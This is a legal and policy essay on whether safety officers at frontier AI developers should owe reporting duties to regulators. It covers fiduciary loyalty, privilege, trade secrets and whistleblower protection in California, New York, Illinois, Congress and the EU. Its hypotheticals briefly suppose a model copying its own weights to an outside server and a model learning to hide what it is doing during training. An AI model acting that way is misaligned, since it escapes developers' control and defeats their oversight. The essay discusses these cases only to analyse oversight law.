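A duty to report might discourage people from telling the officer about problems, and the officer cannot correct or report a problem they never hear about. An engineer who notices a strange test result may be willing to mention it to a colleague who can help interpret it. If that colleague had to inform the government within three days, the engineer might wait until they were certain, ask a lawyer first, or avoid putting anything in writing. Executives might also leave the officer out of early discussions. The CJEU seems to accept part of this reasoning, since in *Leistritz* it treated the data protection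 officer's duty of secrecy as one of the rules that support their independence.

Whether a duty to report does more harm than good depends on how many staff it discourages from speaking to the officer. Suppose that staff bring 80 safety problems a year to an officer with no duty to report, who persuades management to fix 60% of them, or 48. Now suppose that a duty to report makes management fix 90% of the problems the officer hears about. The officer would need to hear about only 54 to do better than before, so the duty would do more harm than good only if it kept more than about a third of the 80 problems from reaching the officer. If management had been fixing only 30% of the problems, that threshold would be about two-thirds. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why the argument from trust is strongest at companies that already listen to their safety staff.

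Aviation provides some evidence for the argument. In 1975 the FAA invited pilots to report safety problems, including their own mistakes, but many distrusted an agency that could punish them. NASA, which has no such power, took over collecting the reports in 1976 and removes names from them. It has since received well over a million reports. However, the information still reaches the government. Pilots wanted protection for themselves, so a law could require a safety officer to report a problem without naming the colleague who raised it. This would help less at an AI company, where only three or four people may have seen a particular result.

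Existing AI laws also limit what a safety officer can keep confidential. The officer's knowledge usually counts as the company's, so an engineer who tells the officer about a critical safety incident probably triggers the company's reporting deadline. The officer can offer confidentiality only for less serious matters, such as near misses and puzzling results. The regulator would also learn the most from a direct duty to report in these cases, so lawmakers must choose between giving the regulator that information and letting engineers speak confidentially.

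### Can management ignore a protected officer?

The best evidence on independent officers in practice comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities. Its *Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024) gives the findings of a 2023 investigation by 25 authorities into how organisations treated their data protection officers. The authorities received 17,490 completed questionnaires.

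Most organisations seem to listen to their data protection officers. In the median country in the EDPB's *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), about 54% of respondents said the organisation followed the officer's opinions very well, and another 36% described its record as good. No more than 4.35% of respondents in any country reported that an officer had been dismissed or otherwise penalised for doing the job. The board called the results "encouraging" but noted that too many officers still lacked independence or resources.

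But about 15,100 of the replies came from organisations and only about 2,400 from officers. The organisations were describing their own compliance, often to an authority that could fine them. Where the answers came from officers, they were less flattering:

| Average share of respondents who said that | Organisations | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| the organisation follows the officer's opinions very well | 61% | 47% |
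| the officer always has enough information | 55% | 40% |
| the organisation always consults the officer on data protection issues | 28% | 21% |

Part of the gap may reflect differences between countries, because most authorities surveyed either organisations or officers, not both. The gap is still what one would expect if managers overestimated how well they listened.

Some organisations also broke the rules meant to make officers independent. In the median country, nearly 14% of respondents said that the officer received instructions on how to do the job, which the GDPR forbids. On average, 17% said that they did not expect the officer to report to top management at all. Only 36% said the organisation always recorded its reasons when it rejected the officer's advice, and 26% did not answer. Without a record of the reasons, a regulator will later find it hard to tell whether management seriously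 considered the advice.

Authorities can fine an organisation up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking these rules. Belgium's authority issued eight decisions concerning data protection officers between 2020 and 2023, including on their independence and access to top management. An AI regulator would need similar powers and have to check whether executives consulted the safety officer.

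The arrangement would probably work less well at a frontier developer than these findings suggest. Much of a data protection officer's advice concerns contracts, forms and security settings, which an organisation can often change fairly cheaply. A safety officer might ask a company to delay a model on which it had spent billions of dollars. The survey also included no question about whether colleagues confided in the officer, so it cannot show whether the lack of a duty to report made staff trust these officers more.

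### Reporting only the disagreements

The German radiation rule would fit OpenAI's 2025 framework particularly well. Under a similar rule for AI, OpenAI's leadership would have to send the regulator its reasons whenever it rejected a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. The regulator would probably receive few reports, but each would concern a risk that the company's own experts had wanted to reduce.

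The rule would also protect some of the trust between the officer and other staff. An engineer could raise a concern knowing it would stay inside the company if management dealt with it. The officer would not have to choose between staying silent and informing on the chief executive, because the chief executive would have to send the report.

Management could still get around the rule by persuading the officer not to make a formal proposal, or by accepting the proposal and then doing nothing. Lawmakers could require the officer to put serious recommendations in writing, and treat a remedy as rejected if the company had not carried it out by an agreed date. The officer would also need protection when contacting the regulator directly, since a company that hid a rejection would probably object.

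A greater weakness is that the rule has no effect when the officer and management agree. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra would not have led to a report, and neither would Anthropic's disagreement with METR over the warning threshold if Anthropic's officer sided with the company. If OpenAI's safety staff and executives both thought the irregular activity in May was unimportant, a regulator would have heard about it only under a broader duty, such as the duty of openness that senior British bankers have.

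## Would a duty to the regulator conflict with loyalty to the company?

Loyalty to the company would rarely stop a safety officer from making a report required by statute, because company law already expects officers to obey the law even when that costs money. A conflict is more likely when the evidence is uncertain, continuing is legal and a pause would be expensive. The officer may also know trade secrets or legal advice that the company wants to keep from the government.

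### What loyalty means in Delaware

The law of the state where a company is incorporated generally decides what its officers owe it, wherever they work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, are Delaware corporations, although DeepMind also has a British company governed by English law. Meta was a Delaware corporation in 2025, when newspapers reported that it was considering a move to Texas. xAI began as a Nevada company.

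Delaware's Supreme Court held in 2009 that officers have the same fiduciary duties as directors, according to the law firm Potter Anderson's case summary, *Gantler v. Stephens*. A commentator at another firm, Allen Matkins, objects that officers, unlike directors, are agents of the company, so officers' duties come from agency law. If so, a safety officer must follow the company's lawful instructions and keep its secrets.

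On either view, officers must pass on bad news. In a lawsuit, McDonald's stockholders accused David Fairhurst, its global chief people officer, of ignoring widespread sexual harassment. Fairhurst argued that only directors had a duty of oversight. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster disagreed in an opinion published by the Delaware Courts in January 2023. He held that officers must make an honest effort to set up ways of learning about problems in their own area, and must either deal with warning signs or "report upward". Boards meet only about six to ten times a year, so they depend on officers for information.

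Laster relied partly on an earlier case about the airline Tower Air, whose officers had allegedly done nothing when the director of safety told them about aircraft maintenance problems. A federal appeals court let the claim proceed, writing, "Lives are on the line." By the same reasoning, executives who ignored a safety officer's report that a model had copied its own weights could be disloyal to the company, and so could a safety officer who hid the copying from them.

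However, this duty is hard to enforce. Officers are liable for poor oversight only if they acted in bad faith, for example by deliberately ignoring a warning. The claim also belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to sue. Duane Morris reported that Laster dismissed the same claim against Fairhurst in March 2023 because the stockholders had not shown that the board was unable to make that decision. If a safety officer warned an AI developer's board and the directors chose to do nothing, those directors would be unlikely to sue anyone over it.

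Directors who do want to act may not have the power. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it. Altman returned four days later after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left. A duty to report to the board would not have helped much if the directors could not act on what they heard.

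### Why a statutory duty narrows loyalty

In April 2010, an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Months earlier, a foreman had told his supervisor that the ventilation system was faulty, and the supervisor had told him not to worry. Stockholders later accused Massey's managers of deliberately breaking safety laws to produce more coal.

A Delaware judge considered these accusations in 2011. He explained that Delaware companies may pursue only lawful business by lawful means, so directors or officers who knowingly make a company break the law are disloyal to it, even if the company profits. Executives who think a safety law is foolish can lobby to change it, but must try to comply in the meantime.

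Supporters of a direct duty can build on this principle:

1. An officer owes loyalty to a company that may act only within the law.
2. Loyalty therefore never requires an officer to break the law for the company's benefit.
3. If a statute requires the officer to tell a regulator about an incident, staying silent breaks the law.
4. Loyalty therefore cannot require the officer to stay silent.

On this argument, the statute limits what the company can ask of its officer. The company never had a right to the officer's silence about that incident, so the officer does not have to choose between two valid obligations.

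The second step is the weakest. The judge in the Massey case was discussing officers who made the company break the law, whereas a direct duty would rest on the officer personally. An officer who kept quiet might break the law without the company doing so. Agency law largely fills this gap, since an agent does not have to follow unlawful instructions, including an instruction to commit an offence. A chief executive who ordered the officer not to report might also be guilty of helping to break the statute. The argument seems sound where the duty is clear.

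The Massey case also shows why supporters want a duty that a government can enforce. The judge thought the stockholders' claims were strong enough to survive an early attempt to dismiss them. But another coal company then bought Massey, and the stockholders lost the right to sue on its behalf (see Justia's *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation*). Their loyalty claims never produced a judgment against anyone. Federal prosecutors later won a conviction against Don Blankenship, the former chief executive, for conspiring to break federal mine safety standards, and he went to prison for a year.

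### When the risk is uncertain and the pause is expensive

Suppose a model's written reasoning becomes hard to follow during training. The company can legally continue, but the safety officer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has learned to hide what it is doing, and recommends a pause that would cost $300 million. The executives have read the same evidence and think the chance is 1%. If the model is hiding something, it will eventually cause $10 billion of harm, including $2 billion to the company.

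| | Expected harm at the officer's estimate (10%) | Expected harm at the executives' estimate (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| To the company | $200 million | $20 million |
| To everyone, including the company | $1 billion | $100 million |

A company that counted only its own losses would continue whichever estimate it used, because the pause costs more than $200 million. If it counted everyone's losses, it would pause if it used the officer's estimate but not if it used the executives'.

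The Massey principle doesn't help the officer here, since nobody is proposing to break the law. The officer should make the case for a pause to the executives and, with this much at stake, probably to the board. If the directors make an informed and honest decision to continue, a Delaware court will almost certainly respect it. An officer who then went to the regulator would be disclosing the company's secrets to challenge a lawful decision, so a duty to the regulator would conflict with loyalty to the company.

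A broader statute could resolve much of the legal conflict. Under a duty of openness like the one senior British bankers have, the officer would probably have to tell the regulator about the disagreement, and loyalty would have to give way, as it does for an incident. The officer could still argue inside the company for a pause and then carry out the board's decision. A duty to stop the work would conflict with loyalty much more sharply, because the officer would be overruling the board when the board might be right.

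However broad the duty, an officer would sometimes be unsure whether the law required a report. Under Delaware's fiduciary law, an officer is not normally liable for carelessness unless it amounts to gross negligence, which there means something close to recklessness. But the company might not need to prove gross negligence if it sued for breach of a confidentiality agreement. An immunity like that of British bank staff would therefore need to cover any report that an officer reasonably believed the law required, even if a court later decided that it didn't.

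### Do public benefit corporations change the answer?

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, so their directors can give more weight to outsiders than directors of an ordinary company can. In the example above, Anthropic's board could count the $8 billion of harm to other people as well as the $2 billion of harm to the company. But it would still have to decide whether to believe the officer's or the executives' estimate of how likely those harms are.

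Delaware law also gives directors a lot of freedom. Anthropic told investors that it is "required to balance" its stockholders' interests against its wider obligations. On its website, Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the same law as permitting this balance and giving the board "legal latitude". Both descriptions are fair because Delaware requires directors to strike a balance, but treats an informed, disinterested decision as satisfying that duty unless nobody of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. People harmed by the company cannot sue the directors for striking the balance badly.

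An ordinary board could also easily defend a $300 million pause by saying that an accident would damage the company's reputation and future profits. The difference between an ordinary company and a public benefit corporation matters more when someone makes a very generous offer for the whole company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), argues that even if Twitter's directors had distrusted Elon Musk, his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their fiduciary duties. Directors of a public benefit corporation would have more freedom to refuse.

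OpenAI has a stricter rule for safety. When it restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California secured a commitment that, on safety and security issues, its directors would consider only its mission and not stockholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI can also require the company to halt a release. If the directors keep that commitment, they should give no weight to investors' share of the $300 million when they consider the officer's recommendation. This would reduce the conflict between safety and loyalty more than public benefit status alone does.

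But neither company's structure gives a safety officer who disagrees with the board a right to go to the regulator. The directors decide how to balance the interests or serve the mission, and the officer's job is to advise them. A court would probably ask whether a statute required or protected the officer's report, even if the officer sincerely believed it would benefit humanity.

### What Anthropic's stock market listing adds

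Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Public investors have relatively little control over the company because the founders hold a majority of the votes and the Long-Term Benefit Trust has power over the board. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. The founders' majority also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it is exempt from some requirements for independent directors.

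The listing still makes it easier for stockholders to sue over the balance between profit and safety. The stockholders who bring such a case against a public benefit corporation must own at least 2% of its shares or, if it is listed, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, so the 2% rule alone would have required a stake of about $35 billion. An investor with $2 million in shares could now sue, arguing that Anthropic had spent too much on safety or too little. Such a case would be hard to win, but a board that had rejected its safety officer's advice might have to explain why in court.

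A listed company can also get into trouble for describing a problem as only possible when its staff know it has already happened. In 2018, Google discovered a fault that had exposed the private data of users of its social network, Google+. Its parent company, Alphabet, did not mention the fault in its next two quarterly reports and said in both that the risks to its business had not materially changed. A federal appeals court let investors sue in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

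In its filing, Anthropic warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If the safety officer knew that a specific danger had already appeared, the company would have a legal reason to hear about it before writing its next report to investors, so loyalty and candour would both favour reporting it. A confidential report to a regulator would not usually force Anthropic to announce the problem publicly, because the SEC's rule against selective disclosure mainly covers what companies tell investors and market professionals.

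On the other hand, the share price now gives a daily measure of what bad news costs the company. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggested that investors test whether the authority to pause a release "survives a missed revenue target". Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had predicted that some investors might value the company less because of its public benefit status. Mowshowitz thought the filing played down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety.

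Anthropic paused general releases eleven days after the listing, which is early evidence that it will still accept some cost. But the pause came from Amodei, so it is little evidence of what would happen if the safety officer wanted a pause and he didn't.

### Trade secrets

A useful report would often contain confidential information, such as how the developer trains or monitors a model. Agents must not disclose their employer's secrets for their own or someone else's purposes. But the *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, has long allowed an agent to reveal that the employer is committing or about to commit a crime. An agent also normally has to give the employer important information, but the *Restatement* makes an exception if doing so would violate a "superior duty" to another person. If a regulator ordered a safety officer to keep an investigation secret,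 that exception could protect the officer from a complaint that they had not told the company.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives stronger protection. It exempts people from liability under American trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

This would protect an officer who told California that the company was illegally hiding an incident. It might not protect one who reported only the incident, since a model can behave dangerously without anyone breaking the law. It also does not mention foreign officials, so an American officer who sent the same information to the European AI Office could not safely rely on it. And the officer might have to prove that the protection applied. In 2016, a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the insurer Unum's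 trade secrets claim against an employee who had taken company documents to his lawyer, because it was too early to tell whether the protection covered him.

A statute creating a direct duty could close these gaps by protecting any report it required. It would also need rules for how the regulator stores the information, because a report might describe how to get around a model's safeguards, which both the company and the public have good reason to keep secret.

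### Legal advice the officer has seen

A safety officer will probably ask the company's lawyers whether an incident is reportable. Legal privilege generally lets the company keep their advice from regulators and courts. The Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) that privilege protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts. An officer with a duty to report could therefore tell the regulator that a model had copied its weights, but withhold the lawyer's memo about whether the copying met the legal definition of a reportable incident.

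A company might try to hide the facts by having its lawyers commission the investigation. Capital One, an American bank, tried this after hackers stole data on about 100 million people in 2019. It argued that a security firm's report on the breach was protected from disclosure because a law firm had directed the work. A court ordered the bank to give the report to the people suing it, because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons. A frontier developer would have the same difficulty keeping the results of routine safety tests secret, since it needs those tests whether or not anyone sues.

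The greater danger is to the officer. Privilege belongs to the company, so an officer who stays silent because the company's lawyers said a report was unnecessary may not be able to prove it later. Kurt Lofrano, a Wells Fargo executive, had this problem when the government sued him and the bank, alleging among other things that the bank had failed to report faulty mortgages to the federal housing department. Lofrano wanted to show that he had relied on legal advice, but in 2015 a judge would not let him because the bank held the privilege and refused to waive it.

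A safety officer in Lofrano's position could face a personal penalty for following advice that only the company was free to reveal. A law could prevent this by letting officers disclose the advice in their own defence, or by requiring developers to pay for officers to have an independent lawyer. Lawmakers could limit the harm to the company by following American banking law, which lets a bank give privileged documents to its regulator without losing the right to withhold them from everyone else.

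### How the rules for lawyers stopped short of a duty to report

Congress faced a similar problem when it regulated lawyers after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, because lawyers have stronger duties of confidentiality than most employees. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, it told the SEC to make rules for lawyers who represent listed companies before the agency.

Under those rules, a lawyer who finds credible evidence of a material violation, such as securities fraud, must report it to the company's chief legal officer, or to both that officer and the chief executive. The chief legal officer must look into it. If the lawyer does not get an appropriate response within a reasonable time, they must take the matter to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the full board. The company can also set up a special committee to receive these reports. The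 lawyer *may* tell the SEC without the company's consent, but only in limited circumstances, such as when reasonably necessary to prevent a violation likely to cause investors substantial financial harm.

The SEC had wanted to go further and, in November 2002, proposed a "noisy withdrawal" for cases in which the board did not respond properly and serious harm was likely. An outside lawyer would have had to stop representing the company, tell the SEC within one business day that they had done so for "professional considerations", and disown any misleading document they had helped to file. An in-house lawyer could have kept the job but would have had to stop working on the matter and disown any such document.

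Many lawyers objected that clients would stop confiding in them. The SEC then suggested that the company, rather than the lawyer, could report the withdrawal. The SEC adopted neither version, and its final rules of 2003 kept only the permission to disclose. The Washington State Bar Association warned its members that this permission might not protect them if the state's own ethics rules required secrecy, but the SEC insisted that its rules prevailed.

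This history is often a useful precedent for opponents of a direct duty, because the SEC decided not to make lawyers inform on their clients even after two enormous recent frauds. But companies need to speak freely to lawyers partly because lawyers defend them against the government. Safety officers don't have that job, so there is less reason to keep what they know confidential. Most states also let lawyers disclose confidential information to prevent death or serious injury, and New Jersey requires them to warn the authorities if a client is likely to cause either through an illegal act.

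A noisy withdrawal may suit safety officers better than it suited lawyers. The officer would first have to raise a safety problem with the board, which would give the company a chance to fix it. An officer who still could not support the release might only have to tell the regulator that they had withdrawn their approval for safety reasons. The notice would reveal no trade secrets or legal advice, and the regulator could then ask for details.

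### Company directors who answer to the government

In some American companies, people who help run the business already have written obligations to the government. A foreign-owned defence contractor can work on classified projects only if it limits its owner's influence, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency supervises these limits.

The strictest of the common arrangements is a proxy agreement. The foreign owner gives its voting rights to American citizens who have security clearances and no previous ties to the owner, and the agency must approve them. These proxy holders run the company largely independently. The owner keeps a say over only a few major decisions, such as selling the business, merging it or declaring bankruptcy.

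A special security agreement is less strict. BAE Systems, Inc., the American arm of a British defence company, has one. The owner can put its own representatives on the board, but outside directors approved by the agency must outnumber them. A security committee of outside directors and executives with clearances oversees the protection of classified information. The company must report to the agency every year on how well it has followed the agreement, including any breaches.

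These agreements reconcile the two loyalties mainly through consent. The owner agrees in advance that the proxy holders or outside directors will put national security first and withhold certain information from the owner, so doing this is not a betrayal. They are still expected to protect the owner's legitimate commercial interests in other business decisions. The agreements also typically require the company to cover these people's legal costs and liabilities unless they are grossly negligent or commit wilful misconduct.

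The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks. It uses similar agreements outside the defence industry, some of which require a government-approved security director. When the Japanese company SoftBank bought control of the telecoms company Sprint in 2013, Sprint gave this role to Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had been the most senior US military officer.

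The government mainly enforces these agreements against companies. In August 2024, CFIUS announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile for failing to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and failing to report some incidents promptly. It also disclosed an $8.5 million penalty in a case where a company's majority shareholders had removed all its independent directors, leaving the security director position vacant. The agreements show that a company can employ people with obligations to the government, but they offer little evidence about what happens when those people face personal punishment.

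An AI law could copy the method by making developers agree, in the safety officer's contract, to allow any report the law requires and to pay the officer's legal costs. The method would not fit perfectly, because a defence contractor accepts these terms to get government work, and its directors mostly protect American secrets from a foreign owner. A safety officer might have to give the government evidence against the company itself, including against the executives who signed the contract.

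## Could the company still dismiss or sideline the officer?

A frontier developer can dismiss its safety officer for almost any reason except a report that the law protects. In California, an officer who makes such a report has fairly strong rights, and a court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. But those rights depend on what the officer reported and who received it. They also give little protection to an officer who keeps the job but loses the budget, staff or access needed to do it well.

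### What California protects

SB 53 protects "covered employees", defined in the text on FindLaw as those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A safety officer clearly fits, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the definition could include anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team. Early drafts also protected contractors, board members and corporate officers, but legislators dropped them in the final amendment, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. A safety officer hired as an outside consultant might therefore have no protection under SB 53.

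Under the FindLaw copy of the retaliation section, a covered employee may go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to deal with the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

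Suppose the officer reports that a model has copied its weights to an outside server. The company may have had no duty to report the copying, so the officer may not be exposing a violation. To be protected, the officer would then need reasonable cause to believe that the copying had created a catastrophic risk. The officer could argue this about a capable model outside its developer's control, but the company's lawyers would probably dispute it. The law sets its casualty threshold at more than 50, so a risk of 49 deaths would not be enough, as the Institute for Law & AI points out.

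The list of recipients also leaves out the Office of Emergency Services, the agency that receives the company's incident reports. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, partly fills this gap by protecting employees who report legal violations to any government agency. An officer could therefore tell the agency that the company had illegally failed to report an incident. But neither section clearly protects an officer who reports a danger that breaks no law to the agency. If California required officers to report directly to the Office of Emergency Services, the state would need to add that office to the list.

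An officer who sues must show that the report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the officer anyway. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating as soon as there is reasonable cause to believe it broke the law, and an appeal does not suspend that order. The judge must also consider whether the dismissal would make other employees afraid to speak up.

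Lawyers disagree about whether an officer could recover damages for retaliation under California's AI whistleblower law. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) advises employers that employees can sue for damages for any harm they suffer. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* complains that the statute's remedies are ambiguous and do not include compensatory or punitive damages. The retaliation section mentions legal fees and injunctions but not damages. It also preserves remedies under other state laws, so an officer could probably get damages under either this statute or another law.

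The penalty for retaliation is small compared with the penalty for failing to report an incident. Under section 1102.5, as published by FindLaw, an employer can owe the employee up to $10,000 for each violation. A large developer that fails to report an incident can owe $1 million.

### New York, Illinois, Congress and Europe

New York's original RAISE Act protected employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns. The amended version has no whistleblower section, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The omission matters less because New York's general labour law still protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, without requiring 50 casualties. An officer who reported a serious but legal danger might be better protected in New York than in California, although the New York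 law normally expects workers to try to raise the problem with their employer before going to the government.

Illinois copied most of California's wording and added its emergency management agency to the list of recipients. But the whistleblower section of *Public Act 0538 104th General Assembly* leaves out California's rules on proof, injunctions and legal fees, and the new law gives individuals no right to sue. Officers would have to sue under the state's general Whistleblower Act instead. METR notes that the new law also amended the Whistleblower Act to protect people who disclose violations in good faith. The amendment does not specify who must receive the disclosure, so it may even protect an officer who goes to the press.

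No federal law protects AI employees specifically. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, thought the amendment was the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. Congress had enacted neither version when they wrote in August.

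The bill would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face breach and warned a government body. It is unclear whether current law would protect that person.

A dismissed employee who won under the bill could get their job back, along with double back pay and damages. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point out that the bill protects reports about a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, so a company could defend itself by citing almost any response. If executives had answered the officer's warning with a short review that found nothing wrong, the officer might have to prove that the review was inadequate. The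 bill also covers only violations of federal law, although the states have written most of America's frontier AI rules.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026, and the AI Office has an online tool for receiving them. The directive protects contractors, managers and shareholders as well as employees. Once a whistleblower shows that they made a report and then suffered harm at work, the employer must prove that the report was not the reason. The directive also lists forms of retaliation short of dismissal, such as transferring someone's duties or giving them a bad performance review.

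The directive covers breaches of the AI Act and conduct that defeats the Act's purpose, but not every danger. It is also of little use to most safety officers, because they work in the United States. British law applies instead to Google DeepMind's staff in London. It protects people who report dangers to health and safety, and it sets no limit on compensation.

| Law | Does it protect a report of a danger that is legal? | What could a dismissed officer get? |
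|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic | A court order against retaliation, legal fees and probably damages |
| New York, general labour law | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Their job back, lost pay and sometimes punitive damages |
| Illinois, SB 315 and Whistleblower Act | Yes | Their job back, lost pay and damages, under the Whistleblower Act |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Yes, but the company's response may matter | Their job back, double back pay and damages |
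| EU Whistleblower Directive | Only if it also breaches or undermines the AI Act | Depends on the country |

### When reporting is the officer's job

Companies pay safety officers to find and report problems. Some American courts have held that whistleblower laws protect employees who step outside their normal role to challenge their employer, but not those who are doing their job. In 1996, a federal appeals court rejected a claim by Lori McKenzie, a personnel director who lost her job after warning her company that it might be breaking overtime law. The court reasoned that such warnings were part of her job, so she had not taken a position against the company.

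This makes some sense, because a company that receives a hundred memos a year from its compliance department can't treat each one as the start of a lawsuit. But it also means the people best placed to find wrongdoing may have the least protection.

The nuclear industry also faced the question of whether the law protects workers who report problems internally. In 1984, one federal appeals court protected a quality control inspector who had reported safety problems, partly because contractors could otherwise dismiss inspectors for doing their work too well. Another ruled the same year that the law did not protect an inspector's internal report. Congress settled the matter in 1992 by explicitly protecting nuclear workers who report problems to their employer.

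California's whistleblower retaliation law, Labor Code section 1102.5, applies "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties", so it does not exclude safety officers because reporting is part of their job. This wording took effect in January 2014, according to the law firm page *Labor Code § 1102.5, California's Whistleblower Retaliation Law*, although Advocate's *This is not a race* notes that many California courts had already taken this view.

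SB 53's own retaliation section does not contain the phrase. But a court would have little reason to exclude routine reports, because the section protects only people whose job is to deal with these risks. If it did not cover reports made as part of that job, it would protect almost nobody.

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases, but employees whose main duties are compliance or internal audit usually do not qualify. The SEC did not want them to profit from information that their companies had hired them to find and correct. These employees can still get an award if they reasonably believe that a report is needed to prevent substantial financial harm to investors, if the company is obstructing an investigation, or if 120 days have passed since they told the right people inside the company. In 2014, the SEC paid more than $300,000 to an employee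 in an audit and compliance role who had reported wrongdoing internally and waited the 120 days.

This rule does not allow companies to dismiss compliance staff. But an AI law that copied it would pay an engineer, and not the safety officer, for reporting the same information. The 120-day wait would also be far too long for AI.

### Would a direct duty make dismissal harder?

A direct duty would strengthen the officer's legal position. In most American states, employers can normally dismiss people without a reason, but not for doing something the law requires. An officer dismissed for making a required report about the copied weights would therefore have a claim even if no whistleblower statute covered the report. In California, section 1102.5 also protects employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law, so it would probably protect an officer who ignored an order to stay silent. The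 officer would no longer have to show that the danger was catastrophic, only that the duty applied.

Opponents can reply that a duty would make reporting routine. If an officer sent the regulator 20 reports a year and the company dismissed the officer after the twentieth, the company could point out that it had tolerated the other 19. The officer would need evidence that the last report was different, such as an angry message about it from the chief executive.

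A 90-day rule like California's could create the opposite problem by making an officer too hard to dismiss. Gitau and colleagues explain that SB 497, another California law, presumes retaliation if a company punishes an employee within 90 days of certain protected activity, and they want Congress to adopt a similar rule. An officer who had to report every three months would nearly always be within 90 days of a report. The company could still win by showing a good reason for the dismissal, but it would start almost every dispute at a disadvantage. Lawmakers could avoid this by applying the presumption only to reports of specific incidents or dangers, not to scheduled reports.

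On balance, a direct duty would help the officer, as long as the law also included California's phrase about job duties. Without that phrase, a court that followed the reasoning in McKenzie's case could conclude that Congress had required reporting without protecting the people who do it.

### Proving why the company did it

Even an officer with strong legal rights may struggle to prove why the company dismissed them. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the Swiss bank UBS, had to certify under SEC rules that his published reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to make the reports more favourable to the bank. UBS dismissed him soon afterwards, in 2012, and said it was cutting jobs.

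A jury awarded Murray about $900,000 in 2017. An appeals court overturned the verdict because the judge had not told the jury it had to find that UBS meant to retaliate. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in 2024, holding that an employee only has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. In 2025, the appeals court overturned the verdict again over another part of the judge's instructions and ordered a new trial, 13 years after Murray lost his job.

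Murray's position was close to that of an AI safety officer with a duty to certify. His personal legal obligation gave him a clear reason to resist the traders, but it did not keep him in his job or get him paid quickly. A court order like the one SB 53 allows could have helped him much sooner.

Dismissals at AI companies can be just as hard to interpret. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company said it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male employee, and not because of her objections. She denies discriminating against him. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. If she had brought a claim under SB 53, she might have lost even if the company had dismissed her for objecting, because a danger to children is not a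 catastrophic risk under that law unless it could cause harm on an enormous scale.

Companies need to stop leaks, which gives them another possible reason to dismiss an officer. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Section 1102.5 does not apply to an employer's actions against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets, and an officer's report about a model would often contain trade secrets. SB 53's retaliation section has no such exception, so an officer in California would be safer relying on SB 53.

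*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed about 17% of those exposed by someone outside senior management. In 82% of cases where the employee was named, they said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed as a result.

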